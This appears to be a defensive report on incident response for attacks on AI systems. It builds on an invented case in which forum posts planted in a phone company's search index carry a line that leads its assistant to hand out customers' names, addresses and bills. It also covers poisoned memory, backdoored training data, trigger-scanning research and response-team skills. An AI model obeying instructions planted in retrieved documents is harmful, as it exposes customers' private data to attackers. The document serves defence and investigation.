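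On 2, 5 and 9 March, an attacker posts three forum answers about resellers, shops that manage phone contracts for other people. In one line of each, the attacker tells the assistant that anyone who mentions the "partner desk" has already passed the identity check. The company's software adds the posts to the search index overnight. The attacker then opens chats, mentions the partner desk and asks about other people's accounts. The assistant retrieves the posts, looks up the accounts and gives out names, addresses and recent bills. By 20 March the attacker has used 180 chats to collect the details of 140 customers.

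This is indirect prompt injection, though some guides call it context poisoning or RAG poisoning.

### Preparation

A responder to an ordinary break-in wants an up-to-date list of the company's computers, records of who signed in, and clean backups. The phone company needs these too, but its list must also include the model, the model's instructions, the document index and every tool the assistant can use. Five kinds of record determine how much the team can find out later.

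| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, word for word | What the assistant disclosed, and to whom |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Which documents the leaking chats have in common |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether a recent change caused the behaviour |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Which customers' accounts the assistant opened |
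| Memory, with the time of each change | Whether hostile text has survived in saved notes |

A session number should link these records so that an investigator can reconstruct a whole chat. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists twelve log fields that cover most of the first four rows. None of them is for the contents of memory, although a summary by the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) recommends recording changes to memory.

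Full logs are expensive to store and contain customers' personal data, so a company has to decide in advance how long to keep them. In this case, 18 days passed between the first planted post and the discovery, so a company that deleted prompts after 14 days would have lost the attacker's earliest chats.

The company should also decide beforehand how to run the assistant during an investigation. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents advice from In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies. The guidebook recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The phone company's plan might be to switch off account lookups and answer general questions from a small set of approved help pages.

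### Detection and triage

Conventional detection looks for malicious programs, stolen passwords and unusual network traffic. An attacker who manipulates a chatbot into revealing another customer's data uses none of these, and the Cloud Security Alliance points out that the network records the attack as an ordinary successful request.

Lambros thinks the signs of an attack on an agent move into the model's reasoning, where they would be hard to monitor. This attack is easier to detect because the assistant opens accounts that don't belong to the person in the chat. If the company logs each tool call with the user's identity, ordinary code could compare that identity with the account holder's and raise an alarm on the first day. The phone company has no such alarm, so it learns of the attack on 20 March, when a customer complains that a stranger knew the amount of her last bill.

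Triage means checking that a report is real and deciding how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on data and how far the attack has progressed, rather than handle them in the order they arrive. These factors work just as well for a leak through a chatbot.

Teams may be less used to asking whether there is an attacker at all. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95 per cent were unintentional. The collection predates today's assistants and provides little evidence about leaks of account data, but it is a good reason to consider an ordinary malfunction first. The opposite mistake is also possible, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that AI incidents can look like a normal data breach or a compromised account.

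An analyst at the phone company searches the tool calls and finds the 180 chats. According to the retrieval log, at least one of the three posts was in the prompt each time. Without that log, the team would have to search 40,000 documents for a few lines that might look harmless.

Responders usually confirm a cause by replaying the incident. Microsoft notes that this is less reliable with AI, because the same prompt may produce a different answer each time. The analyst therefore replays one chat 40 times on an isolated copy of the assistant with made-up accounts. The assistant leaks data in 14 of the 20 runs with the posts in the index and in none of the 20 runs without them.

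The comparison is only fair if the copy has the same model version, instructions and settings as the original had on the day of the incident. Lambros calls these details a "reproducibility envelope" and warns that an investigation fails if nobody recorded them beforehand. The phone company depends on its supplier to tell it when the hosted model changes.

### Evidence and containment

After an ordinary break-in, a responder copies disks and logs, and records who has handled the copies in case the matter goes to court. In this attack, the team also needs the text of the posts, the state of the index, the memory notes and the assistant's exact answers, which it can't recreate later by repeating the questions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying the index before containment starts, because quarantining a document changes the evidence. Even with complete records, the team can't tell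 why the model followed the planted line, which is still a research problem.

The team may want to use an AI tool to summarise the 180 transcripts. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests this but warns that attackers can target such tools. The transcripts and posts contain instructions that have already fooled one model, so the team should run the tool in isolation, with no access to customer data.

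Containment usually means disconnecting an infected computer or disabling a stolen account. Disconnecting the assistant's server would stop the leak, but also the service for everyone. Lambros recommends restricting what an agent may do instead of which part of the network it can reach. For the phone company, that means switching off the account lookup tool. This ends the disclosures even if there are more planted posts. It also destroys no evidence, so the team needn't wait for the copies.

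The team should then check who else uses the index before it blocks the attacker's accounts, quarantines the three posts, pauses imports from the forum and stops the assistant from writing to memory. Saul points out that other systems may depend on a knowledge base that a team wants to isolate, and the company's own call-centre staff might search the same documents.

Nelson and colleagues describe a choice between stopping an intruder at once and watching to learn more. Watching makes little sense while the assistant is giving out real customers' details. They also suggest setting a time limit for each containment measure, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. Staff can look up accounts by hand for a while, but probably not indefinitely.

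### Deleting the documents or restoring the index

A team removes an ordinary intruder by deleting the malicious programs and fixing the vulnerability that let them in. The phone company can remove the hostile text in two ways.

The team can delete the three posts, including every passage and cached copy that the search software made from them. This is quick and leaves the other 39,997 documents in place, but it only works if the team has found every planted post. If the attacker planted a fourth and hasn't used it yet, the retrieval log won't connect it to any leak. A random check of 1,000 documents would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of including it.

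The company can instead restore the index from the night of 1 March, before the first known post. This removes everything the attacker added in March, whether or not the team knows about it. But the company also loses 600 legitimate documents that staff and customers have added or changed since then, including the new prices. Deleted documents come back, perhaps including some removed for privacy reasons. The company also needs a dated copy of the index and the right start date for the attack, because a post from February would survive.

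Combining the two seems best. The company restores the old index, deletes anything that should have stayed deleted, and then checks the 600 documents before adding them back. A team can practically review 600 documents, but probably not 40,000. If nobody kept a copy of the index, the team has to purge the posts and accept a higher risk of missing one.

Neither method cleans the assistant's memory. During the chats, it may have saved a note that the attacker is a verified reseller, and it could rely on that note after the posts are gone. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a case in which researchers planted false reasoning in agents' memories just by talking to them. A medical agent later used that reasoning when answering questions about a patient. The phone company therefore has to delete every note from the affected chats, which it can do only if it recorded when and where each note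 originated.

The model will still follow instructions in documents, so the company adds ordinary code to the lookup tool that blocks access to every account except the signed-in customer's. It also stops adding forum posts to the index without review.

### Recovery and review

In a conventional recovery, staff restore systems from clean backups, install patches and confirm that everything works. With the assistant, a few successful tests prove very little. If it still leaked data in a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent tests would be

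(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a leak rate of 1 per cent, 20 tests would all look clean 82 per cent of the time. The team would need about 300 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak. It should also vary the wording of the tests, because an attacker would vary theirs. The new check in the lookup tool is easier to verify because it either refuses access to a stranger's account or doesn't, regardless of the model's request.

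The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases with extra monitoring. The company might bring back general questions first and account lookups a week later. Lambros says recovery should also produce evidence for managers and auditors, so the team keeps its test results and a record of who approved each phase. The team can also use the tool calls to identify the 140 customers and tell them what the attacker saw, which the law may require.

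The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident. Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to finish. The phone company could warn its model supplier on the first day and use the review for slower changes, such as keeping nightly copies of the index, logging changes to memory and practising the containment plan. It could also submit the case to MITRE's ATLAS so that other companies can learn from it.

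### If the training data was poisoned

If the company had trained the model further on old customer chats, and the attacker had planted the false rule in some of them, the words "partner desk" would work as a trigger even with no hostile document in the index.

The same alarm on tool calls would detect the leak, and switching off account lookups would still contain it. But the team would find nothing unusual in the retrieval log, so it would have to replay the leaking chats on the current model and on the version from before the training. If the current model leaks even with no documents in the prompt, and the older one doesn't, the training data is the likely cause.

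The company can then restore the older version if it kept a copy and the attack hadn't started before that version was trained. To build a new version, it must remove the tampered chats and retrain from the clean model, because a backdoor may survive further training of the compromised model.

To find the tampered chats, the team needs to know which data went into each version of the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking whether users' inputs end up in training data. One of its playbooks uses a program to look for unusual labels or shifts in the data, with an example threshold of 0.85 for marking an item as anomalous. A person then decides whether the anomalies are poisoning. The playbook doesn't cover removing poisoned data or retraining the model.

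The company's position is worse if the poisoning happened at its supplier. It can't inspect the supplier's data or retrain the original model, so it can only ask for a repair or switch to another model. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which data is accidentally mislabelled and three companies are involved. The developer maintains that its model is fine, the company that trained it further has no logs to show what happened, and the customer never learns the cause. A contract requiring the other companies to keep logs would help more than a better investigation afterwards.

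### Machine-readable playbooks

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes six playbooks, each a set procedure for one kind of incident. They use CACAO, a format that security software can read. The software could carry out some steps itself, such as running a search, and pass others to a person.

The closest match to the invented incident is the playbook for "Poison-RAG", an attack on systems that recommend products or articles. Its steps are as follows:

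1. Software inspects new tags on items and looks for suspicious ones.
2. It temporarily removes a suspicious item from the search index.
3. It alerts the staff responsible for the tags.
4. A person corrects, deletes or approves the tags.
5. Software rebuilds the index.
6. It logs the incident.

This would be a reasonable way to remove the forum posts, but the detector checks tags, and the attacker hid the instructions in ordinary text. A second playbook, for prompt injection, scans retrieved documents for known attack patterns. It has separate branches for hostile text from a user, a web page or an agent's settings. If the text comes from a web page, the software filters the page or ranks it lower, then alerts the security staff.

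Neither playbook has a step for copying the index before changing it, although the framework recommends this elsewhere. They also lack a step for finding affected customers, so a team that followed only the playbooks could clean the index and never learn about the 140 people whose details had leaked.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes the playbooks as immediately usable, but five of the six, all except the one on poisoned training data, use a "decision" step and an "incident-response" type that aren't in the framework's own lists of what CACAO allows. Software that followed those lists strictly would reject all five. A team could correct the files easily, but the errors suggest that nobody ran them in a program that enforces the format.

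The rest of the framework is more useful to a response team than the playbooks. It matches containment measures to the design of the system, so a team resets the memory of an assistant that has it, quarantines the data sources of a RAG system and disables the tools of an agent. It also separates the duties of model suppliers from those of the companies that use the models. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer writing in *Thought for the week* in October 2026, still considered the framework useful and observed that few organisations had updated their playbooks for AI.

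### Other guides

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. It introduces the subject through short accounts of known cases, including the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot and an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer. It also gives criteria, organised by the layers of an AI system, for telling an AI incident from an ordinary cyber incident. These would be most helpful during triage, when the phone company doesn't yet know whether the fault lies in the model, the documents or the lookup tool.

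In-Q-Tel's guidebook, first published in 2024, has a wider scope. It covers any undesirable or unexpected AI behaviour that harms or could harm people or property, whether or not there is an attacker. Brennen lists nine topics for a response policy, including who makes decisions, how staff reproduce an incident, when they should watch an attacker instead of intervening and how they handle evidence. The list is a good basis for a policy, but an analyst couldn't use it to learn how to clean an index.

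Japan's AI Safety Institute judges systems by how well their operators can observe and control them. A company has limited control if it can see a problem but can't intervene, and it tends to shut down more than necessary when it can't find the cause. The phone company can observe its assistant fairly well because it logs the documents the assistant retrieves, and it can control the assistant by quarantining a single post.

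One of the institute's scenarios resembles the invented incident. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and its call-centre assistant starts telling everyone that returns are free. In the bad version, customers flood the warehouse with returns, no one can find the cause and the company suspends its use of AI. In the good version, monitoring software detects the changed text and switches to a backup list.

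The AI Safety Institute hopes that an AI system it calls an "Incident Judge" will eventually work out the cause of an incident and choose the smallest effective containment measure. This could save time, but a judge that reads poisoned documents may be vulnerable to the attack it is investigating, so it would need strict limits on what it could switch off.

### How far anyone has tested these procedures

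Little public evidence shows whether any of these procedures works in a real incident. The Japanese scenarios are hypothetical, and the institute calls its book a conceptual framework, with implementation guides still to come. In-Q-Tel runs role-playing exercises with fictional AI systems, which can test whether people know their roles but not whether a technical repair works. In May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described its framework for investigating attacks on AI as a draft.

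The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates its framework with five case studies. In four of them, researchers attacked AI systems to show that it was possible. The fifth is a real breach, the 2019 theft of data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One, but it didn't involve an AI system. The attacker broke into cloud storage through a badly configured firewall. None of the five cases is evidence that the recommended responses work.

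A basic, inexpensive test would be to plant three hostile documents in a copy of a company's index and measure how long the response team takes to find them, how many it misses and whether it correctly identifies the affected accounts.

### NIST's plans

The US government's AI Action Plan asked NIST to help bring AI into the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams. At the workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two initial workstreams. The first would update cybersecurity incident response for attacks on AI. The second would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

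Teams first needed a definition of an AI incident. In July 2025, OWASP observed that no authoritative government body had defined one, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). For attacks, Raunak and Cihon took a working definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA and industry. It covers any event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or information stored on any of them. The phone company's case qualifies because the attacker tampered with the assistant's documents and obtained private data.

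SP 800-61r3's definition of an ordinary incident includes violations of security or acceptable-use policies. The working definition for AI has no such clause, so merely breaking a chatbot's rules may not count as an AI incident. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, also excludes from the definition the use of AI to make an attacker's phishing more convincing. He asked the workshop which actual incidents call for new guidance in SP 800-61, and what to recommend when only the attacker uses AI.

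Several documents have followed that use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. The practices cover monitoring, evidence, shutdown, renewed containment and reporting. But they deal with significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take, so they exclude actions directed by an adversary, including the phone company's incident.

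Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the ten practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One does cover coordination with affected parties, but the advice is mainly for the organisations running the agents, and a company whose systems an agent has entered would need its own guidance.

On 9 November NIST released a new draft of its attack taxonomy, this time by Maia Hamin. It may give responders more consistent names for what they find. A week earlier NIST had published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. The report leaves for future work the update to SP 800-61, better methods of collecting evidence, and a clearer division of duties between those who develop, deploy and use the models.

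## What expertise do response teams have to add?

A conventional response team has people who can trace an intruder through a network. In the phone company's incident, the team also needed someone who could run a fair comparison between two versions of an assistant and judge whether the assistant's behaviour came from a planted document or from its training. AISIRT, the AI response team at the Software Engineering Institute, is an early attempt to add those skills to a response team.

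### How AISIRT works

AISIRT grew out of reports that CERT/CC was already receiving. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Greg Touhill, director of the institute's CERT Division, described many reports of attacks on data supply chains, algorithms, hardware and software. People were also scanning AI systems to learn which models and frameworks they used. The team started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

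It isn't entirely clear whom the team serves. The founding announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, covers everything from "lifestyle platforms" to critical infrastructure, with an emphasis on defence and national security. At the 2024 RSA security conference, Touhill and Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, described a narrower focus on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use. The team's sponsors are in the US defence and homeland security departments. Anyone can report a flaw through CERT/CC's form, but a hospital or a small company probably shouldn't count on AISIRT to handle its incident.

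The team has four components: an incident response element that deals with attacks, a vulnerability discovery toolset, a vulnerability management framework for handling weaknesses once they are found, and a situational awareness service that follows threats to AI systems. Without "AI" in their names, these could be the parts of any large response team. McIlvenny and Touhill modelled the structure on a conventional team and kept the existing rules for handling incidents.

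Most of the staff roles are also familiar, including system and database administrators, network engineers and researchers who study attackers. The team adds machine learning practitioners. The team lead has to explain technical findings to the people affected. Specialists from the university and its partners join when a case needs them. CERT/CC drew on the institute's experts in much the same way in 1988.

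AISIRT covers three kinds of vulnerability:

- **Traditional software vulnerabilities**, such as the buffer overflow in TensorFlow. McIlvenny and Touhill also mentioned programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, which can leak sensitive information from memory.
- **Adversarial machine learning weaknesses**, such as a classifier's vulnerability to stickers on a road sign.
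- **Flaws that allow joint attacks** on software and model, as in the case of the Proofpoint email filter.

Touhill gave no number of cases, and all the reports were under embargo when he spoke, so outsiders couldn't check which kind was most common. He said some were "self-inflicted wounds", caused by developers who skipped established software engineering practices in a race to get to market. Most of the AI-related CVE entries that Maugeri later counted were also traditional flaws. A team that hired only machine learning researchers would be poorly equipped for much of this work.

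After about six months, McIlvenny and Touhill concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that mature security processes should evolve to cover them. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder and that tools for identifying the vulnerabilities weren't ready. McIlvenny expected at least 20 per cent of the team's structure to change.

Bieringer and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in *Mind the Gap*, calling the use of existing reporting methods for AI security "doomed to fail". They doubted that the right organisation would take ownership of a vulnerability, and thought it unclear what others would need to know to learn from an incident. The two positions are easier to reconcile if each task is considered separately. AISIRT's experience supports keeping the trusted contact point, the embargo and the network of makers, and Bieringer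 and colleagues' objections do not rule these out. Their doubts apply more to working out what went wrong and who can fix it, where AISIRT also reported difficulty.

As of 2026, AISIRT reviews AI reports with CERT/CC, including those that arrive through FLARE-AI. McIlvenny, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, wants AI researchers to enter the security field, learn from it "and change it where it needs to be changed". She compares this to how security teams earlier took on industrial control systems and cloud computing.

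### Skills from intake to response

At intake, an analyst has to get enough detail from the finder for someone else to repeat the attack. For a web server, the version number and the harmful request may be enough. For a model, the analyst also needs to know how the finder accessed it, what instructions and tools it had, and how often the attack worked. A finder who reports "It showed me another customer's bill" could have seen this once in 200 attempts or every time. Existing analysts can learn to ask these questions from a checklist and a few worked cases.

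Some reports will involve harm that neither security staff nor machine learning specialists can judge. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend consulting psychologists about harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists about a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. Their advice is for red teams, which attack a system to help its owner defend it, but it also suits the staff who take in reports. A response team doesn't need to employ these experts, but its staff should know whom to call. Sinha and colleagues also recommend limiting red-teamers' exposure to harmful content and offering them support afterwards. People who read reports all day may need the same protection.

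Analysis requires the most new expertise. In the abstract of its RSA Conference talk, *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, AISIRT asks how to tell a design defect from data poisoning or an adversary's attack. Touhill called telling an attack from a defect "the acme of skill". An AI system may run on several companies' clouds and use several programming languages, so investigators have many places to look. He added that if a model keeps learning, they can never return to the exact moment of the failure. This is less of a problem for a model that doesn't change in use.

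Sinha and colleagues identify three properties that make AI systems different to test: domain, emergence and opacity. Domain matters because AI often does jobs that ordinary software does badly, such as recognising objects or driving, and an analyst needs tools suited to the job. Researchers studying cyberattacks on communications between self-driving cars, for instance, built simulators to assess the risk of a collision. Emergence means a failure may appear only in rare conditions, or far from the piece of data that caused it. Opacity means nobody can find the reason for a failure by reading the model, as a programmer can by reading source code. Response teams have some practice with opacity, since they often analyse malicious programs without the source code.

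Analysts also need basic statistics, because a few failed attempts to reproduce an attack prove little, as do a few clean tests after a repair. If an attack works one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59 per cent of the time, and the analyst may close a valid case. A short course could teach this to someone who has never trained a model. Teams need a specialist to look for a backdoor in a model's parameters or to design an adaptive attack that tests a defence.

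Coordination mostly uses skills that response teams already have, such as persuading competitors to cooperate and agreeing on a publication date. Sinha and colleagues expect unpatchable flaws to require longer timelines and involve more parties, especially when people have downloaded the model. The coordinator therefore has to understand how one company's model ends up in another's product. A list of the product's components, called a "software bill of materials", could help. In a 2026 interview with FIRST, Chris Butera of CISA discussed a G7 effort to set the minimum contents of such a list for AI.

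Conventional engineers may be the best people to carry out the response itself. Sinha and colleagues point out that a secure system can contain insecure components if it has the right controls around them. Engineers already know how to restrict permissions, isolate a program and watch its connections. But they need a specialist to test whether a new filter withstands an adaptive attacker, and only someone with the model and suitable data can retrain it.

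The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work.

| Stage | Existing analysts, after training | Machine learning specialists | Shared laboratory or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Record the model version, access and success rate | Advise on unfamiliar attacks | Developer confirms which version was running |
| Analysis | Repeat the attack, read the logs, check the surrounding code | Design adaptive attacks, look for backdoors and poisoned data | Laboratory supplies computing power and isolated copies; developer checks training records |
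| Coordination | Contact the makers, agree on publication | Judge which other models may share the flaw | Developer identifies customers who use the model |
| Response | Restrict tools, isolate systems, monitor | Test whether the mitigation holds | Developer retrains or withdraws the model |

A laboratory can't replace the developer when the model is available only as a hosted service. The US AI Action Plan, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, mentions "fly-away kits", portable equipment that responders take to a victim's site. A kit could hold tools for copying a document index or testing a downloaded model. But it couldn't hold the secret parameters of a commercial model, so the team would need a contact at the developer who can be reached at any hour.

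### Hiring specialists

The CERT Division's hiring requirements suggest that a small team would struggle to copy AISIRT. The Software Engineering Institute's job advertisement, *AI Security Software Engineer*, describes a role building machine learning tools, analysing security data and supporting red teams. Candidates need eight years of experience with a bachelor's degree, five with a master's or two with a doctorate. They must also obtain a US security clearance, which rules out many foreign researchers.

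The advertised job requires an understanding of software engineering. Experience of building AI systems and knowledge of cybersecurity are only preferred, perhaps because few applicants have both. One advertisement can't establish that such people are scarce, but a team that serves a small country would struggle to compete for them.

Few teams need a full-time specialist on every shift. A national team could train two or three analysts to collect evidence and reproduce simple attacks, and share a specialist with other teams for harder work. AISIRT already borrows experts from across its university, and Touhill said the CERT Division exchanges information with more than 3,900 companies. Sharing works less well in the first hours of an incident, so local analysts must at least be able to contain an attack alone.

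AI developers also need training in security. McIlvenny and Touhill called for secure development courses designed for AI developers, and for red teams to test AI systems throughout development. Both measures could reduce the number of ordinary mistakes that reach a response team.

### The same words with different meanings

Machine learning researchers and responders can misunderstand each other because they use the same terms for different things. The term that causes the most trouble may be "threat model". To many researchers, a threat model is a mathematical assumption about the attacker. For the stop sign classifier described earlier, it would be that the attacker knows every weight and can change each pixel by at most 0.1. Researchers can then judge whether a defence holds under that assumption without having to show that such an attacker exists.

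Responders start with an adversary whom someone has observed or has reason to expect. They want to know what the adversary is after, which tools it uses and how it got in before. Security teams answer these questions with records from their systems and intelligence that other teams share.

Responders and machine learning researchers can each draw the wrong conclusion from the other's work. A responder who reads that a classifier is "robust" may not realise that the guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which excludes a sticker. They may also dismiss an attack that requires full knowledge of the weights, although anyone can download the weights of many models. A researcher may spend months on a subtle attack while criminals get past the same system with simpler tricks. A report would be clearer if it stated both the mathematical limits of the attack and who could realistically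 carry it out.

The term "red teaming" causes similar confusion. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a realistic adversary under agreed rules of engagement. AI developers often use the term for any search for bad behaviour in a model. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA's Spring and Bawa treat the practice as part of software testing and evaluation. A company that says it has "red-teamed" its assistant may have tested thousands of hostile prompts without checking whether an intruder could change the assistant's documents.

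AI red teams and cyber red teams have had little to do with each other. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers didn't report scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. Published papers may not reflect what companies do privately, but the split is between the same skills that AISIRT tries to combine.

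Some differences are only in vocabulary. A working group at FIRST lists "model training data tainting" among its subjects, while NIST's taxonomy uses the term "data poisoning". An analyst who searches for one term could miss guidance that uses the other. A shared glossary would fix that, but it won't be enough for "threat model", where the two sides also reason differently. Working on the same cases together would probably help more.

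### Exercises

In 2024 CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held its first tabletop exercise on AI. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined incident. AppSec Adventures' *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025) reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours practising a joint response to attacks on AI-enabled systems. The exercise focused on how agencies, companies and infrastructure providers should coordinate. The organisers held a follow-up exercise in San Francisco and used the lessons from both in the collaborative's playbook, which is the source of NIST's working definition of an AI incident.

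AppSec Adventures doesn't give details of the simulated attack or a measure of how well the participants handled it. The exercise is therefore evidence that agencies and companies wanted a common procedure, but not that they could have diagnosed a poisoned model. A four-hour discussion can reveal that nobody knows whom to call without testing whether an analyst would spot malicious text in a document index.

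Later work on exercises within FIRST has been more general, but it is relevant to AI. A contributor to FIRST's blog reported in July 2026 that the same problems, including dense response plans and unclear authority to make decisions, recur across hundreds of operations and exercises. At the phone company, for example, a delay in deciding who may switch off account lookups would have exposed more customers, however good the analysts were. At FIRST's annual conference in June, John Hollenberger of the security company Fortinet presented ChaosStack, a type of exercise in which a team faces several competing events at once instead of one step at a time.

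An exercise for attacks on models should also make teams work out the cause, which would test the skill Touhill considered hardest. The organisers could give some teams an assistant trained on poisoned data and others an assistant trained on badly labelled data, without telling any team whether there was an attacker. They could then count how many teams diagnosed the problem correctly and measure how long each took to contain the harm.

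### FIRST and teams outside the United States

The mission of FIRST's AI Security SIG (special interest group) is to advance the use of AI, especially language models, for security and incident response. Attacks on models are not its main subject. Its first goal is to help defenders use AI, and its second is to understand how attackers use it, though the second also mentions the security of AI systems themselves. The group lists adversarial attacks, tainted training data and model robustness under "other related aspects". It also filters AI news for its members, which would help a small team with no time to follow the research.

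The subject gets more attention at FIRST's conferences. At the 2026 conference in Denver, which drew 700 people, Cheng-Lin Yang and Lily Chen of the company CyCraft spoke about an attack on responders, in which malicious documents change the analysis an AI tool gives a security team. In an interview before the conference, Vijay Sarvepalli and Christopher Cullen discussed vulnerability coordination and the dangers of "pickle" files. Developers often save models in this format, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it.

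A technical meeting in Amsterdam in March 2027 will focus on AI, with talks on prompt injection, model poisoning and forensics in AI environments. Admission will be free, but FIRST won't pay for travel, so the teams with the least money may find it hardest to attend.

FIRST has changed its formal guidance less, and its services framework for response teams still dates from 2019. Security Magazine reported at the time that the framework would be the basis for further work on the knowledge, skills and abilities a team should have. That work would be a natural place to add machine learning. In 2026 FIRST completed a set of metrics for all five service areas in the framework. In its news from March to November that year, it announced no revision for AI, no course on investigating attacks on models and no publication by the AI Security SIG. Members may be doing more in private meetings.

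National teams have begun to discuss the problem together. The Software Engineering Institute organised the 21st annual technical meeting for national response teams alongside the Denver conference. Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency reports in *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST* (2026) that the meeting focused particularly on strengthening national incident response "in the age of artificial intelligence". That phrase could cover both attacks that use AI and attacks on models, and the agency doesn't say how much time each received.

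South Korea and Japan have produced written guidance, but response teams still need people who can carry it out. South Korea's Internet and Security Agency published a manual on responding to threats associated with large language models on 7 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Internet and Security Agency issued AI security threat response manual* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) names response teams among the readers of its incident guide and advises them to invest more in detection.

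FIRST's policy group expects AI to do the most harm to organisations that can't afford basic security, including small businesses and underfunded critical services. Many depend on a national or sector team for advice. FIRST already has ways to reach such teams. Over two years, its two African liaisons supported 1,210 security professionals in 33 countries and kept in contact with at least 70 response teams. The same network could be used to offer a short course on receiving AI reports and containing an attack, and a specialist team could help with difficult cases.

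There appears to be no public survey of how many national teams have someone who can reproduce an attack on a model, or know whom to ask. FIRST could find out fairly easily. In the summer of 2026 it sent its members a short anonymous survey about changes to its governance and received 55 replies in just over two weeks.

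## What research do response teams need?

Even a team with the right specialists has to guess at some questions because no reliable method exists for answering them. Responders often can't tell whether an attack caused a failure, or whether someone tampered with a model. They also struggle to find out which other models share a flaw, which products contain a given model, and whether a mitigation worked.

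### Attack or defect

Someone investigating an AI failure may never have a copy of the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the consequences with an invented case. A financial firm's assistant, which runs on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool.

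The model's supplier has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has only its logs and documents. It can show that the suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the transaction checks ran as configured, so it can draw a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator sees only the assistant's answers, and learns that the supplier has since updated the model. It can demonstrate the harm but can't tell whether a poisoned model or a hostile input caused it.

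The organisation that first notices the harm often can't get the best evidence. The exact text the model received disappears quickly unless someone was already recording it. The weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the supplier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that links an answer to the model version, settings and documents that produced it.

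Even with full access, a response team may not be able to establish why a model produced a particular output. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output, is often approximate in large models and hard for another team to reproduce. Researchers have also developed many methods for explaining a model's output, but according to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, nobody has yet evaluated their value as evidence.

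Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations, so its error rate is unknown. Researchers could measure that rate by giving investigators incidents with known causes, including ordinary malfunctions, and counting the wrong diagnoses at each level of access.

### Tampering with a model or its data

A team that can download a suspicious model can examine its weights for a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measured how further training had changed each model and flagged any model whose changes looked more unusual than those in a set of clean models. The method caught every backdoored model but also flagged two of six clean ones, which had been trained with smaller adjustments at each step. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six. With only six clean models, though,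 the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

Other methods, such as Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, search a model's output for the trigger, since a model may memorise some of the poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a test involving insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers tested its basic assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it.

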